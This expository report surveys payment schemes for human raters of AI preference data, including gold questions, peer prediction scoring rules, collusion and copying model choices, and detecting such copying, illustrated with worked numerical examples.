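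Repeating pairs is more informative than expert review when 1 − δ is larger than the average c for the expert, and it saves the cost of the expert. Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their main simulations, so a careful rater makes the same choice on 99% of repeated pairs. They also tried other values.

Real raters seem to be much less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, which implies that c was at least 0.36. Repeated pairs would still be more informative than checks by an expert with typical tastes, unless the average pair was clearer than an 80–20 split. On pairs that split 70–30, the expert would need to check about five times as many judgments to provide as much information as the repeated pairs.

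Raters' consistency depends heavily on the task. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters followed written rules to compare lists of causes and effects drawn from a text, and were 90.5% consistent with themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even qualified raters often contradicted themselves when comparing complex answers, especially on the harder of two sets. A buyer should therefore measure how consistent careful raters are on the actual task before setting a pass mark.

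The bonus must be larger when careful raters are less consistent. Suppose the buyer shows each rater ten pairs twice and pays the bonus if at least seven choices match. A careful rater who makes the same choice 68% of the time would pass 60% of the time, and a guesser would pass 17% of the time. For careful rating to earn an average of $16.67 more in bonus pay than guessing, the bonus would have to exceed $39, about twice as much as with the ten gold questions.

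More seriously, this check rewards shortcuts. Someone who always picks the longer answer would earn the bonus more reliably than a careful rater. Once raters know that the buyer pays for consistency, they may adopt such a rule on purpose.

Swapping the two answers when a pair is repeated exposes raters who always click on the left, because they will contradict every earlier choice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this method when asking people how similar two responses were, and left a long gap before repeating a pair. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. Repeated pairs and gold questions work better together than separately, because gold questions in which the longer answer contains a clear error can catch raters who favor length.

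### Showing raters the gold answers

Some buyers reveal a gold question as soon as the rater has answered it, so that it trains the rater as well as testing them. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tried this with Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around every face in a photograph. After each gold photograph, the workers saw the correct boxes next to their own, a score, and the number of faces they had missed.

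The researchers measured quality by how closely the workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Scheme | Average quality |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 73.7 |
| Regular feedback with a warning about future work | 75.5 |
| Regular feedback with a bonus for accuracy | 74.7 |
| Improved version | 79.3 |
| No feedback, with most of the pay depending on correct boxes | 59.5 |

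Adding a bonus to the feedback worked no better than warning people that poor results could exclude them from future tasks. The improved version tested people more often at first and whenever they failed. It also showed a running score, offered two levels of bonus, and blocked people who failed three gold photographs in a row and had a low average. Any of these changes, including blocking weak workers, could have caused the improvement.

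The worst scheme in the table points to a risk in making most of the pay depend on quality. It guaranteed workers only four cents per photograph, and they had to trust the buyer to pay another four cents for each correct face. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that people were unwilling to do the extra work without a guarantee, even though the buyer had a good reputation.

Feedback also kept quality steady over time. Without feedback, or with it only at the start, people's work got worse as they completed more photographs. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge that workers can easily tell others about a visible gold question, so the buyer must keep adding new ones.

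For preference data, visible gold works best for factual errors. A rater who misses a false citation and then sees the correction may learn to check the next one. If the buyer instead tells a rater that the short necklace answer was "correct", the rater mainly learns which answers earn money.

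## Can raters be paid by comparing their answers with one another's?

Gold questions need an answer key, and matters of taste don't have one. A buyer can instead pay a rater whenever their choice matches that of someone else who judged the same pair. Ho and colleagues did something similar when they paid proofreaders for finding the mistakes that other workers had found. Agreement is a better check on proofreading, where the spelling mistakes are there for anyone to find, than on preferences, where two careful raters can honestly disagree.

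### What a rater earns by agreeing

Suppose a project contains many pairs of one long answer and one short one, and honest raters prefer the long answer 70% of the time. When two of them judge the same pair, both prefer the long answer 52% of the time, both prefer the short one 12% of the time, and they disagree the other 36%. The buyer pays 10 cents for each match.

Two honest raters match on 64% of pairs, so each earns an average of 6.4 cents per pair. A rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either matches an honest rater on 70% of pairs and earns an average of 7 cents.

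The payment also gives careful raters a reason to hide what they think. A rater who prefers the short answer in a pair can infer that it is probably better than most short answers, so the chance that the other rater also prefers it rises from 30% to 40%. But the other rater is still more likely to prefer the long one, so an honest report earns 4 cents on average and a false one earns 6. The buyer then loses the judgments that would have shown when a short answer is better.

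In general, paying for agreement makes honesty the best strategy only if raters expect others to share their view, whichever view they hold (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025, *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*). In this example, only the raters who prefer the long answer expect others to agree with them.

### Paying for what a choice predicts

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a way around this problem in 2005 and called it peer prediction. The buyer uses one rater's choice to predict another's, and pays the first rater according to how accurate the prediction is. A minority view can earn as much as a popular one if it improves the prediction.

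In the example, the buyer should forecast a 40% chance that the second rater says "short" if the first said "short", and about a 26% chance (0.18/0.70) if the first said "long". The first rater is paid the forecast's score, which is commonly $1 minus the square of the error. If a rater prefers the short answer and says so, the buyer's forecast is 40%, which matches the rater's own belief, and the expected payment is 76 cents. If the rater claims to prefer the long answer, the forecast is a less accurate 26%, and the expected payment falls to 74 cents.

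A rater now earns more by answering honestly, but only by two cents. The buyer also has to know the 52%, 12% and 36% figures before paying anyone. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this requirement as a major obstacle to using the method. Most later work avoids the requirement by comparing raters' answers across several items or by asking raters to predict what others will say.

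### Subtracting the agreement that guessing would produce

The best-known rule that uses several items comes from Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. They observe that on a single item, a buyer can't tell whether two raters agree because both looked carefully or because both always give the same answer. With several items, the buyer can estimate how often the two would agree anyway and subtract it:

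score = agreement on the shared pair − agreement across different pairs

The first term is 1 if the two raters make the same choice on a pair they both judged, and 0 otherwise. The second term compares their choices on two different pairs, one that only the first rater judged and one that only the second rater judged. In the simplest version, it is 1 if both chose the same side, left or right, and 0 otherwise. The buyer can also use more of each rater's other judgments. If the first rater chose left in a share f of those judgments and the second in a share g, the second term is fg + (1 − f)(1 − g).

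Suppose one answer in each pair is commonly seen as better, and each of two raters picks it 80% of the time. That answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and both raters see the answers in the same positions. On a shared pair, they agree if both pick the better answer (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both miss it (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), for a total of 0.68. On unrelated pairs, they choose the same side half the time, so the expected score for honest judging is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

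| What the rater does when the other rater is honest | Agreement on the shared pair | Agreement across different pairs | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always chooses left | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reports the opposite of their view | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |

If both raters always choose left, they agree on every shared pair and on every unrelated one, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that raters earn at least as much when they all judge carefully and report honestly as they would under any other pattern of behavior they could settle on.

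The rule also discourages a rater from hiding a preference for short answers, provided the buyer records each choice as "longer" or "shorter". That rater's expected score is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 for an honest report and 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 for a false one.

The scores depend heavily on how the buyer records choices. If the buyer records only left and right, the second term is about 50% for everyone. A rater who always picks the longer answer then scores 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and an honest rater scores 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.14. If the buyer records longer or shorter instead, the first rater scores zero and the honest one scores 0.64 − 0.58 = 0.06. A buyer can therefore remove the reward for a shortcut it has thought of, but doing so also shrinks the reward for honest work. It would need a separate correction for raters who always pick the more confident answer.

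The proof assumes that each item has a hidden right answer, and that a rater who makes an effort finds it more often than chance. It also assumes that the items are independent and similar enough to stand in for one another. Raters are assumed not to know whose answers the buyer will compare with theirs, and to want to earn as much as possible on average after allowing for their effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh had in mind tasks such as spotting adult content or grading homework. They acknowledge that questions without a right answer are harder in one respect, because an honest person may be in the minority.

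### What it would cost to make care pay

In the earlier example, judging a pair carefully took an extra 50 seconds, worth 16.7 cents to a rater who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere. Each point must pay enough for the expected score from careful judging to cover those 16.7 cents. If left and right are equally likely, the expected score is the agreement rate minus 50%.

| How often two careful raters agree | Expected score | Smallest value of a point that makes care pay |
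|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | $0.42 |
| 72% | 0.22 | $0.76 |
| 59% | 0.09 | $1.85 |
| 52% | 0.02 | $8.33 |

The second row uses the agreement rate from OpenAI's summarization project, and the third uses the rate from de Langis and colleagues. The last row describes close pairs, where each careful rater matches the common view only 60% of the time.

Scores can be negative, and few raters would accept a job in which they might owe the buyer money. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score. At an agreement rate of 72%, this would pay a guesser 76 cents per comparison and a careful rater 93 cents, which is very expensive for a 17-cent reward for care.

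A cheaper solution is to add up the scores over 100 comparisons and pay nothing if the total is negative. A careful rater would total about 22 points. A guesser's total would average zero but vary by about seven points either way, and because negative totals pay nothing, the guesser would still be paid for nearly three points on average. For care to be worthwhile, a point would have to be worth about 87 cents, which would give a careful rater a bonus of about $19. This is close to the $19.05 bonus needed with ten gold questions, and the buyer doesn't need to know any of the answers.

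However, buyers need a second judgment on every pair they score, and they usually prefer to spend that money on a new pair. They could have a second rater judge only one pair in five, as long as raters can't tell which pairs they share. Each point would then have to be worth at least five times as much, and each rater's earnings would depend more on luck.

### Scales, forecasts and written reasons

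Raters often say how much better the winner is, so there may be four or more possible answers. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extend the rule to such scales and call the result correlated agreement. The buyer first works out which answers tend to go together. For every two answers i and j, it calculates:

Δ(i, j) = P(one rater says i and the other says j about the same item) − P(i) × P(j)

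If Δ is positive, the two answers count as a match, even if they are different. Suppose raters use each of four answers a quarter of the time. If their answers were unrelated, the first rater would say "A is much better" and the second "A is slightly better" on 6.25% of pairs. If this happens on 8% of pairs, the two answers count as a match. If the first says "A is much better" and the second "B is slightly better" on only 3% of pairs, those answers don't count as a match. The buyer then subtracts matches across different items from matches on the same item, as before.

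Shnayder and colleagues prove that no other behavior pays more than honesty, and that answering without looking at the items pays less. But some dishonest strategies can pay as much as honesty. In this example, if both degrees of preference for A match the same answers, a rater who reports every "slightly" as "much" earns just as much. The buyer can therefore reward raters for choosing the winner honestly, but not for honestly reporting how strongly they prefer it. That may not matter much, since developers usually discard the strength of a preference before training.

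The buyer needs to know only which answers tend to occur together, and can estimate this from the raters' reports if there are enough reports. The simplest extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule counts only identical answers as matches. Shnayder and colleagues found that the grades students gave one another on a large online learning platform didn't meet that extension's conditions.

The peer truth serum is simpler and pays more for matches on rarer answers. In the example of long and short answers, the buyer might divide 10 cents by the share of raters who usually give each answer. A match on "long" then pays 14 cents (10/0.7) and a match on "short" pays 33 cents (10/0.3). A rater who prefers the short answer expects 13 cents for saying so and 9 cents for choosing the long one. Honest judging earns 11 cents on average, compared with 10 cents for always picking the longer answer.

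The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, takes the second way around the need for prior knowledge. Each rater gives their own answer and also predicts what share of other raters will give each answer. The buyer rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than raters predicted. An answer's score is:

log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. If raters predict that 20% will choose the short answer and 30% do, each rater who chose it scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. Those who chose the long answer score log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, although they are in the majority.

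The method relies on people's own views affecting their predictions of others' answers. In the running example, a rater who prefers the short answer expects 40% of others to agree, and knows that raters who prefer the long answer will predict only 26%. This rater therefore expects the average prediction to be lower than the actual share, and so expects to earn more by honestly answering "short".

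This would suit raters with minority tastes, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the original version works only with many raters per item. Buyers of preference data often pay for just one. Dasgupta and Ghosh add that in a later version for small groups, raters can earn the most by all giving the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that buyers will adopt such methods, because asking for predictions is cumbersome and people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

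Raters who give written reasons could also be paid by comparing those reasons. Lu and colleagues score a review by how much it helps a language model predict another person's review of the same item, so the model supplies the knowledge that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser expected the buyer to have. In a second version, they give no credit for what the model could have predicted from a summary of the item. When they tested both versions on reviews of machine learning papers, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by reviews by GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5.

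A buyer could score raters' explanations in the same way, giving no credit for anything the model could predict from the two answers alone. This might catch vague explanations like the ones people gave in Wu's experiment for choices they had never made. But chatbots have become much better since GPT-4, so a rater who pastes in an explanation from a current one might score well.

### Rules built for comparisons

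Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof treats items as independent, but comparisons often aren't. If answer A beats B and B beats C, then A will probably beat C. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment rule on this pattern. Under their rule, each rater needs to judge only one pair.

Suppose Ann compares answers A and B to a prompt. A second rater compares a third answer, C, with B, and a third rater compares C with A. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. If Ann chooses A, she gains a point when the second rater prefers C to B and loses a point when the third rater prefers C to A. If she chooses B, she gains a point when the third rater prefers C to A and loses a point when the second rater prefers C to B.

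With Bradley-Terry scores of 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C, C beats B 62% of the time and beats A 38% of the time. Choosing A therefore earns Ann 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 points on average, and choosing B loses her 0.24. The third answer should be similar in quality to the other two. If C had a score of 3, it would beat B 95% of the time and A 88% of the time, and an honest choice would earn only 0.07 points.

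The proof requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C is larger than either of the other two. The Bradley-Terry formula always has this property. The proof also requires that raters have no reason to favor either answer before reading them, and that they all judge by the same underlying standard.

The rule suits a buyer who has three or more answers to each prompt and doesn't want to pay for the same comparison twice. When two raters judge the same pair, it may be enough to pay them for agreeing. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, prove that this can work for rankings and comparisons, although it fails for many other kinds of question.

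Paying for plain agreement failed with the long and short answers because raters knew in advance which one others would favor. The 2026 proof assumes that raters don't know this, and that the answers have a common underlying order, which each rater perceives with some error. A rater who prefers A should then expect others to prefer A, because the rater's own opinion is the only clue to theirs. The proof allows raters to differ in accuracy and to know far more about the answers than a ranking shows.

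Each rater's score is the number of pairs of answers that the two raters put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders. This would fit projects like InstructGPT, whose raters ranked several answers at once. If two raters rank four answers and differ only on the order of the bottom two, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 4.

Chen and colleagues warn that the rule works less well if raters can all see some cue other than quality, such as the institution of a paper's author. The length of a chatbot's answer is one such cue. Once raters know that longer answers usually win, they can again predict the favorite, and paying for plain agreement rewards anyone who picks it.

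### Pass marks and stochastic dominance

Most of these proofs show that honesty gives the highest average score. Honesty is then the best strategy if pay rises in proportion to the score and raters care only about their average pay. But many buyers pay a fixed bonus to anyone above a pass mark, and even a buyer who pays in proportion may drop the lowest scorers. Raters then care about their chance of passing, and a strategy with a lower average score can give them a better chance.

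Zhang and colleagues give an example in which correlated agreement is calculated from only two shared pairs. If an honest rater chooses left on one pair and right on the other, and a second rater disagrees on both, the honest rater gets the lowest possible score, −1. For raters who match the common view 80% of the time, this happens about 5% of the time. A rater who chooses left on both pairs always scores zero. A buyer who dropped everyone with the lowest score would therefore lose some honest raters and keep everyone who always chose left.

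The problem remains with more pairs. Suppose raters judge 100 close pairs, on which careful raters agree 52% of the time, and the pass mark is zero. Someone who always chooses left still scores exactly zero and passes. Careful raters average 0.02, but their scores vary by about 0.05 either way by chance, so roughly a third of them fail. Raising the pass mark would stop this strategy, but the buyer couldn't be sure that no other strategy would do better than honest answers at the new mark.

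Zhang and colleagues therefore look for scoring rules with a stronger property, called stochastic dominance. A rule has this property if honest answers give a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. Raters should then be honest under any scheme that pays more for a higher score, whatever their attitude to risk. The 2026 proof for rankings shows that plain agreement has this property, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

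If a scoring rule makes honesty best on average, paying by lottery makes honesty best whatever a rater's attitude to risk. If scores run from −1 to 1, the buyer converts a score of 0.18 into a 59% chance of a prize and a score of zero into a 50% chance. Since a rater either wins the prize or doesn't, the best strategy is the one most likely to win, which is also the one with the highest average score.

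However, a single lottery wastes most of the information in the scores. For plain agreement on 100 items, it makes the result ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to the luck involved. Zhang and colleagues recover part of this loss by dividing the items into groups and running a small lottery for each.

Another proposed rule, enforced agreement, applies to questions with two possible answers. The buyer decides in advance how many times each answer should appear and, when scoring, flips some of a rater's answers at random to reach those numbers. Suppose the buyer sets "long" at 70 of 100 pairs. An honest rater's answers need few changes and match another honest rater's about 64% of the time. If a rater chooses "long" every time, the buyer flips 30 of the answers, and the match rate falls from 70% to 58%.

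In simulations with 50 raters and 500 items, Zhang and colleagues calculated what a buyer would have to pay for a given level of effort. Enforced agreement with a bonus for high scorers was cheaper than any rule they tried that paid in proportion to the score. The simulated raters knew how effort affected their pay and responded perfectly, which real raters are unlikely to do.

### Trials with real workers

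In the best-known field test, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen social and financial schemes on Mechanical Turk. The Bayesian Truth Serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers did best. Both combined money with a reason to think about how other people would answer.

The bonuses were tiny, and few workers could have figured out how the truth serum rewarded honesty, so it probably worked more by making people think harder than through its mathematics. The researchers measured accuracy, so the result is more relevant to judgments of fact than of taste.

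Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, tested whether such rules work when a buyer describes them in plain words. They asked 1,135 people on Mechanical Turk to choose the main emotion in each of ten tweets from a list of 20, with options for another emotion or none. Everyone earned $0.50 and could earn a $0.10 bonus, but the stated condition for the bonus varied by group. Some groups had to show extra effort, some had to satisfy experts or professors, and some had to agree with other workers. Two more groups read versions of the peer truth serum. One version promised the bonus for answers that were "more surprisingly common with other workers than collectively predicted", and the other for answers that were novel and agreed with other workers' answers.

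On easy tweets, the wording made no clear difference. On difficult tweets, such as sarcastic ones, people who read the "agree and novel" version agreed with other workers more than any other group did. They also had the highest share of correct answers, but the difference was statistically clear only against the group asked for extra effort. The "surprisingly common" version worked less well, perhaps because it is hard to understand.

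These results can't show whether people read the tweets more carefully, because Madjiheurem and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the most popular for that tweet. Someone who chose the emotion they expected others to choose, rather than the one they saw themselves, would have improved both measures. A study of preference data would need a measure that doesn't depend on agreement, such as how often raters catch a planted error.

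### Raters who want different things

All the rules based on matching share a weakness when raters fall into groups with different tastes. Suppose 70% of raters prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, and each follows their own taste on 90% of pairs. A randomly chosen rater then picks the short answer 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). The table shows expected scores under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for each of the two ways of recording a choice.

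| Rater | Recorded as left or right | Recorded as longer or shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, likes short answers | 0.13 | 0 |
| Honest, likes long answers | −0.13 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the shorter answer | 0.16 | 0 |

In the first column, raters from the smaller group would earn more by flipping a coin than by answering honestly, and more still by imitating the larger group. In the second column, nobody earns anything, because two raters agree no more often on the same pair than on different pairs. Their choices reflect their own tastes, not the particular pair.

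Real projects fall between this example and one in which all raters share a standard. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a shared standard for the quality of language model outputs, but less so for divisive subjects such as politics. Evidence from preference data casts some doubt on this assumption. Many of the disagreements in MultiPref came from differences in taste. In *AttuneBench*, one pair of raters agreed on only 49.1% of comparisons, so a rule that subtracted 50% would have paid them slightly less than it paid people who guessed.

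Chen and colleagues tested their rule on a Japanese survey in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They calculated what each person would have earned from honest comparisons, averaged over 100 random draws. About 78.5% would have had a positive score, compared with about half of people answering at random. Everyone with a negative score would have earned more by reversing all their answers. But with only 100 draws each, luck alone would probably have left about one person in six without a positive score, so unusual tastes explain only part of the remaining 21.5%.

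The results also varied between groups. Among women aged 30 to 49 who had grown up in the Hokuriku region, 69.6% would have had a positive score, compared with 84.2% of younger women from Kanto and Shizuoka. The first group contained only 23 people, so the difference may be due to chance. Nobody in the survey was paid this way, so the data can't show whether people with unusual tastes would have started to hide them.

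Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, say the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice is the assumption that everyone starts with the same expectations. They prove that a large and varied pool can make up for differences in expectations. But they score AI models by how well one model's answer helps to predict another's, which is a different task from matching human preferences. If raters were paid for agreeing with one another, a larger pool wouldn't help the raters who like long answers, because they would still be in the minority.

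A more direct remedy is to compare raters only with people who share their tastes. A revised version of *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) mentions work that combines correlated agreement with sorting raters into clusters. In the example, two honest raters who both like long answers would agree on 82% of pairs and score 0.32. But a rater in their group who always picked the longer answer would agree with them on 90% of pairs and score 0.40. The buyer would no longer penalize the minority, but would still pay raters more for always picking the longer answer than for reading carefully.

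Before changing anyone's pay, a buyer can check for these problems by applying the rule to judgments it already has. If raters whose work has passed a manual check often score below zero, the rule would pay them less than people who guess. The buyer could then use the rule only for pairs on which careful raters mostly agree, such as those where one answer contains a factual error.

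## How do raters collude, and what limits it?

Paying raters for agreement gives them a reason to collude, which means coordinating their answers to get paid without judging. The raters may be friends who settle on a rule in a group chat, or one person may control several accounts. Raters who have never been in contact can get the same result if they all find the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer.

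Suppose a buyer pays two raters 10 cents each when they choose the same answer from a pair. If every rater always chooses the answer on the left, each earns 10 cents a pair. A rater who started reading the answers would choose the right-hand one about half the time and average only 5 cents a pair. This is an uninformative equilibrium because everyone's choices ignore the content and nobody gains by changing alone.

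Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule scores raters on how often they agree on the same pair, minus how often their choices match on different pairs. Raters who always choose the left answer therefore score zero. But always choosing left is still an equilibrium. If all the others do it, a rater who reads the answers also scores zero, because the others choose left on every pair, whether it is shared or not.

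Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) point out in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that, in the original form of peer prediction, honesty is typically not the equilibrium that pays raters the most.

### An experiment with Halloween candy

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested which equilibrium people choose. Players on Mechanical Turk imagined they were children visiting a house on Halloween. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both gave gummy bears the rest of the time. Each child secretly received one candy, and a clown then paid the children according to what they claimed to have received.

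Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. They couldn't talk but could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player earned $1 plus their average payment per round. The clown compared each player with one other player under the first two rules in the table, and with all three others under the next two.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Result by the end |
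|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | 46% of groups all claimed M&M's |
| Both kinds of match pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of groups all claimed gummy bears |
| Anyone who breaks a unanimous claim earns more | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% of groups settled on a three-to-one split |
| Unanimous claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% of groups all claimed M&M's |
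| Flat payment, playing alone | $0.90 | Not applicable | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

At most 5% of groups settled on honesty under either of the first two rules, and none did under the next two. Making the uninformative equilibria unattractive kept players away from them, but many then switched between claims without a clear strategy.

The second rule gave players no reason to prefer either candy. They chose gummy bears because these were slightly more common, at 55%, and some said in the exit survey that they did this deliberately. Raters who notice that longer answers usually win could coordinate in the same way by picking the longer answer.

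The flat payment did best, but that doesn't mean a flat fee would produce careful preference data. Players knew which candy they had as soon as they received it, so honesty took no effort, while a rater has to read two answers to know which they prefer. Gao and colleagues accept that peer prediction may work better when honesty takes effort. The players on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, which may have made them more honest regardless of the payment.

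The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable, and the groups stayed together long enough to learn from one another. Gao and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with new partners in every round, which would be closer to how a large rating platform could work.

### Agreeing on a cheap feature

Raters can get around Dasgupta and Ghosh's newer rule with a shared habit that picks the left answer on some pairs and the right on others, such as choosing the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. They would agree on every shared pair but only half the time on different pairs, so each would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the honest judges in the earlier example.

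*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that this weakness is unavoidable under any payment rule that uses only the raters' reports and doesn't rely on knowing in advance how their opinions are related. In its main example, students grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully to judge its quality, or notice its length and formatting at a glance.

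Such a rule bases payment only on patterns of agreement. If opinions about formatting happen to follow exactly the same pattern as opinions about quality, reports on either earn the same. Judging quality takes effort, so every student is then better off reporting on formatting. For every payment rule of this kind, there is therefore some situation in which all the raters would do better by ignoring quality.

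Even given the proof, honest rating can be the most profitable choice if raters agree more about quality than about any easily judged feature, and if the pay is high enough to justify the effort. But raters could agree almost perfectly, with little effort, by copying a language model's choices.

The table uses the earlier example, in which honest raters pick the commonly preferred answer 80% of the time. Two further assumptions are that the longer answer is the commonly preferred one on 70% of pairs, and that a language model picks the commonly preferred answer 80% of the time. The buyer records choices as left or right.

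| What the rater does | Score when the other rater is honest | Score when the other rater does the same |
|---|---|---|
| Judges honestly | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Uses the alphabet rule | 0 | 0.50 |
| Picks the longer answer | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Copies the model | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The alphabet rule is useless unless other raters also follow it. Copying the model's choices requires no reading, pays as well as honest rating from the start, and pays much more once other raters do it too. If the model picked the favorite 90% of the time, a lone copier would score 0.24, more than an honest rater. Raters therefore don't need to coordinate, because each has a reason to start copying alone.

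### Discounting what a model would say

A buyer that knows which shortcut raters are taking can stop paying for it. Lu and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Kong and Schoenebeck to ask raters for both the superficial signal and their judgment, and reward only what the judgment adds. The buyer can also use a language model to produce the superficial signal instead of asking raters for it.

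In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have a model judge the same pairs as the raters. They then group the pairs by the model's choice. Within each group, they apply correlated agreement, which extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to more than two possible answers.

On pairs where the model chose left, two raters who copied the same output always chose left. Their choices match on every shared pair and across any two different pairs in the group, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Honest raters still agree on 68% of shared pairs. Each chooses left on 68% of the pairs in this group, so their choices on different pairs would match 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). Their score is 0.12, which is lower than before but higher than the copiers'.

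A model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose it always makes the same choice on 80% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Two copiers who ran the model separately would score 0.08. The buyer's own run can't fully predict their agreement, because it doesn't show which pairs the model always answers the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 preference pairs, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. Before the correction, GPT-4's choices had more in common with a human rater's than two experts' choices had with each other. The correction reversed this, as long as the buyer and the copiers used the same model.

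To see whether the method could catch cheaters, Zhang and colleagues replaced some raters with simulated ones. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the dataset's most common answer nine times out of ten. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original rater outscored a randomly chosen cheater.

| Scoring method | Average | Worst tenth of trials, at most |
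|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Correlated agreement | 70% | 43% |
| Statistical estimate of each rater's errors | 68% | 41% |
| Correlated agreement, discounting GPT-4's choices | 85% | 77% |

A figure below 50% means the cheaters tended to outscore the original raters, so a buyer who dropped the lowest scorers would mostly drop the wrong people. Discounting the model's choices prevented this. On three other sets of labels, for whether online comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, discounting improved the average by only one or two percentage points.

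The buyer can run the model on only some of the pairs. In most of the tests, a random half was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and sometimes a fifth was. If the buyer doesn't know which model the raters are using, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each rater with several models and keeping the lowest score.

At 85%, the method is still too unreliable to justify banning people without other evidence. Some of the original raters may have been careless, which would make the method look worse than it is. The older methods sometimes did better when copiers were few or used different models.

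The method is designed to detect raters who copy the model or guess on some of their pairs. It may fail against raters who do the work and then combine their own choice with the model's to raise their scores. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely among people who simply want to avoid effort. They didn't base anyone's pay on the scores, so the experiment measures how well the method detects copying but not whether it discourages copying.

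Better models could make the method much more expensive. The table shows how much a point would need to be worth to cover the 16.7 cents of time that careful judging takes in the running example.

| How often the model picks the common favorite | Honest rater's score | Smallest value of a point that makes care pay |
|---|---|---|
| No discount for the model | 0.18 | $0.93 |
| 80% | 0.12 | $1.45 |
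| 95% | 0.03 | $4.87 |

When a model can predict most people's choices, an honest judgment adds little that the buyer can reward. The models in the experiment included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models, all far weaker than those available to raters in 2026. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may reward the wrong kind of agreement if models become much better than people at the task.

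### Checking some judgments against a trusted rater

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend a simpler approach. The buyer has a trusted person judge a random share of the items and pays raters for agreeing with that person. On all the other items, raters get a fixed payment. Careful work then pays if the buyer checks at least this share:

cost of care / (pay for a checked honest judgment − pay for a checked shortcut)

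Suppose the buyer scores checked judgments with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, using an expert as the second rater, and pays $10 a point. If the expert picks the common favorite 80% of the time, an honest rater earns an average of $1.80 per checked pair, and a rater who uses the alphabet rule earns nothing. The buyer would have to check 9% of pairs to deter raters from using the alphabet rule, and 28% to deter them from picking the longer answer, which earns $1.20 per checked pair.

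If an expert judgment costs $5, these checks add about 46 cents or $1.39 to the cost of each comparison. Fewer checks would be needed if each point paid more, but a rater's pay would then depend heavily on a few pairs. If a model matches the expert as often as an honest rater does, no number of checks will make reading worthwhile for raters.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that, with the peer prediction rules they studied, paying raters for agreeing with one another on unchecked pairs, instead of paying a fixed sum, never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium. Raters who share a shortcut would earn money for agreeing, and the checks would have to outweigh that. In the example, if unchecked pairs also paid $10 a point, the buyer would have to check about 67% of pairs, instead of 9%, before every rater earned more from honesty than from the alphabet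 rule.

They compare the systems only by the number of checks. They had course grades in mind, which cost a teacher nothing to award, so the proof doesn't establish which system is cheaper when raters are paid. They did use the simpler system in a large class over three years and found that it worked well.

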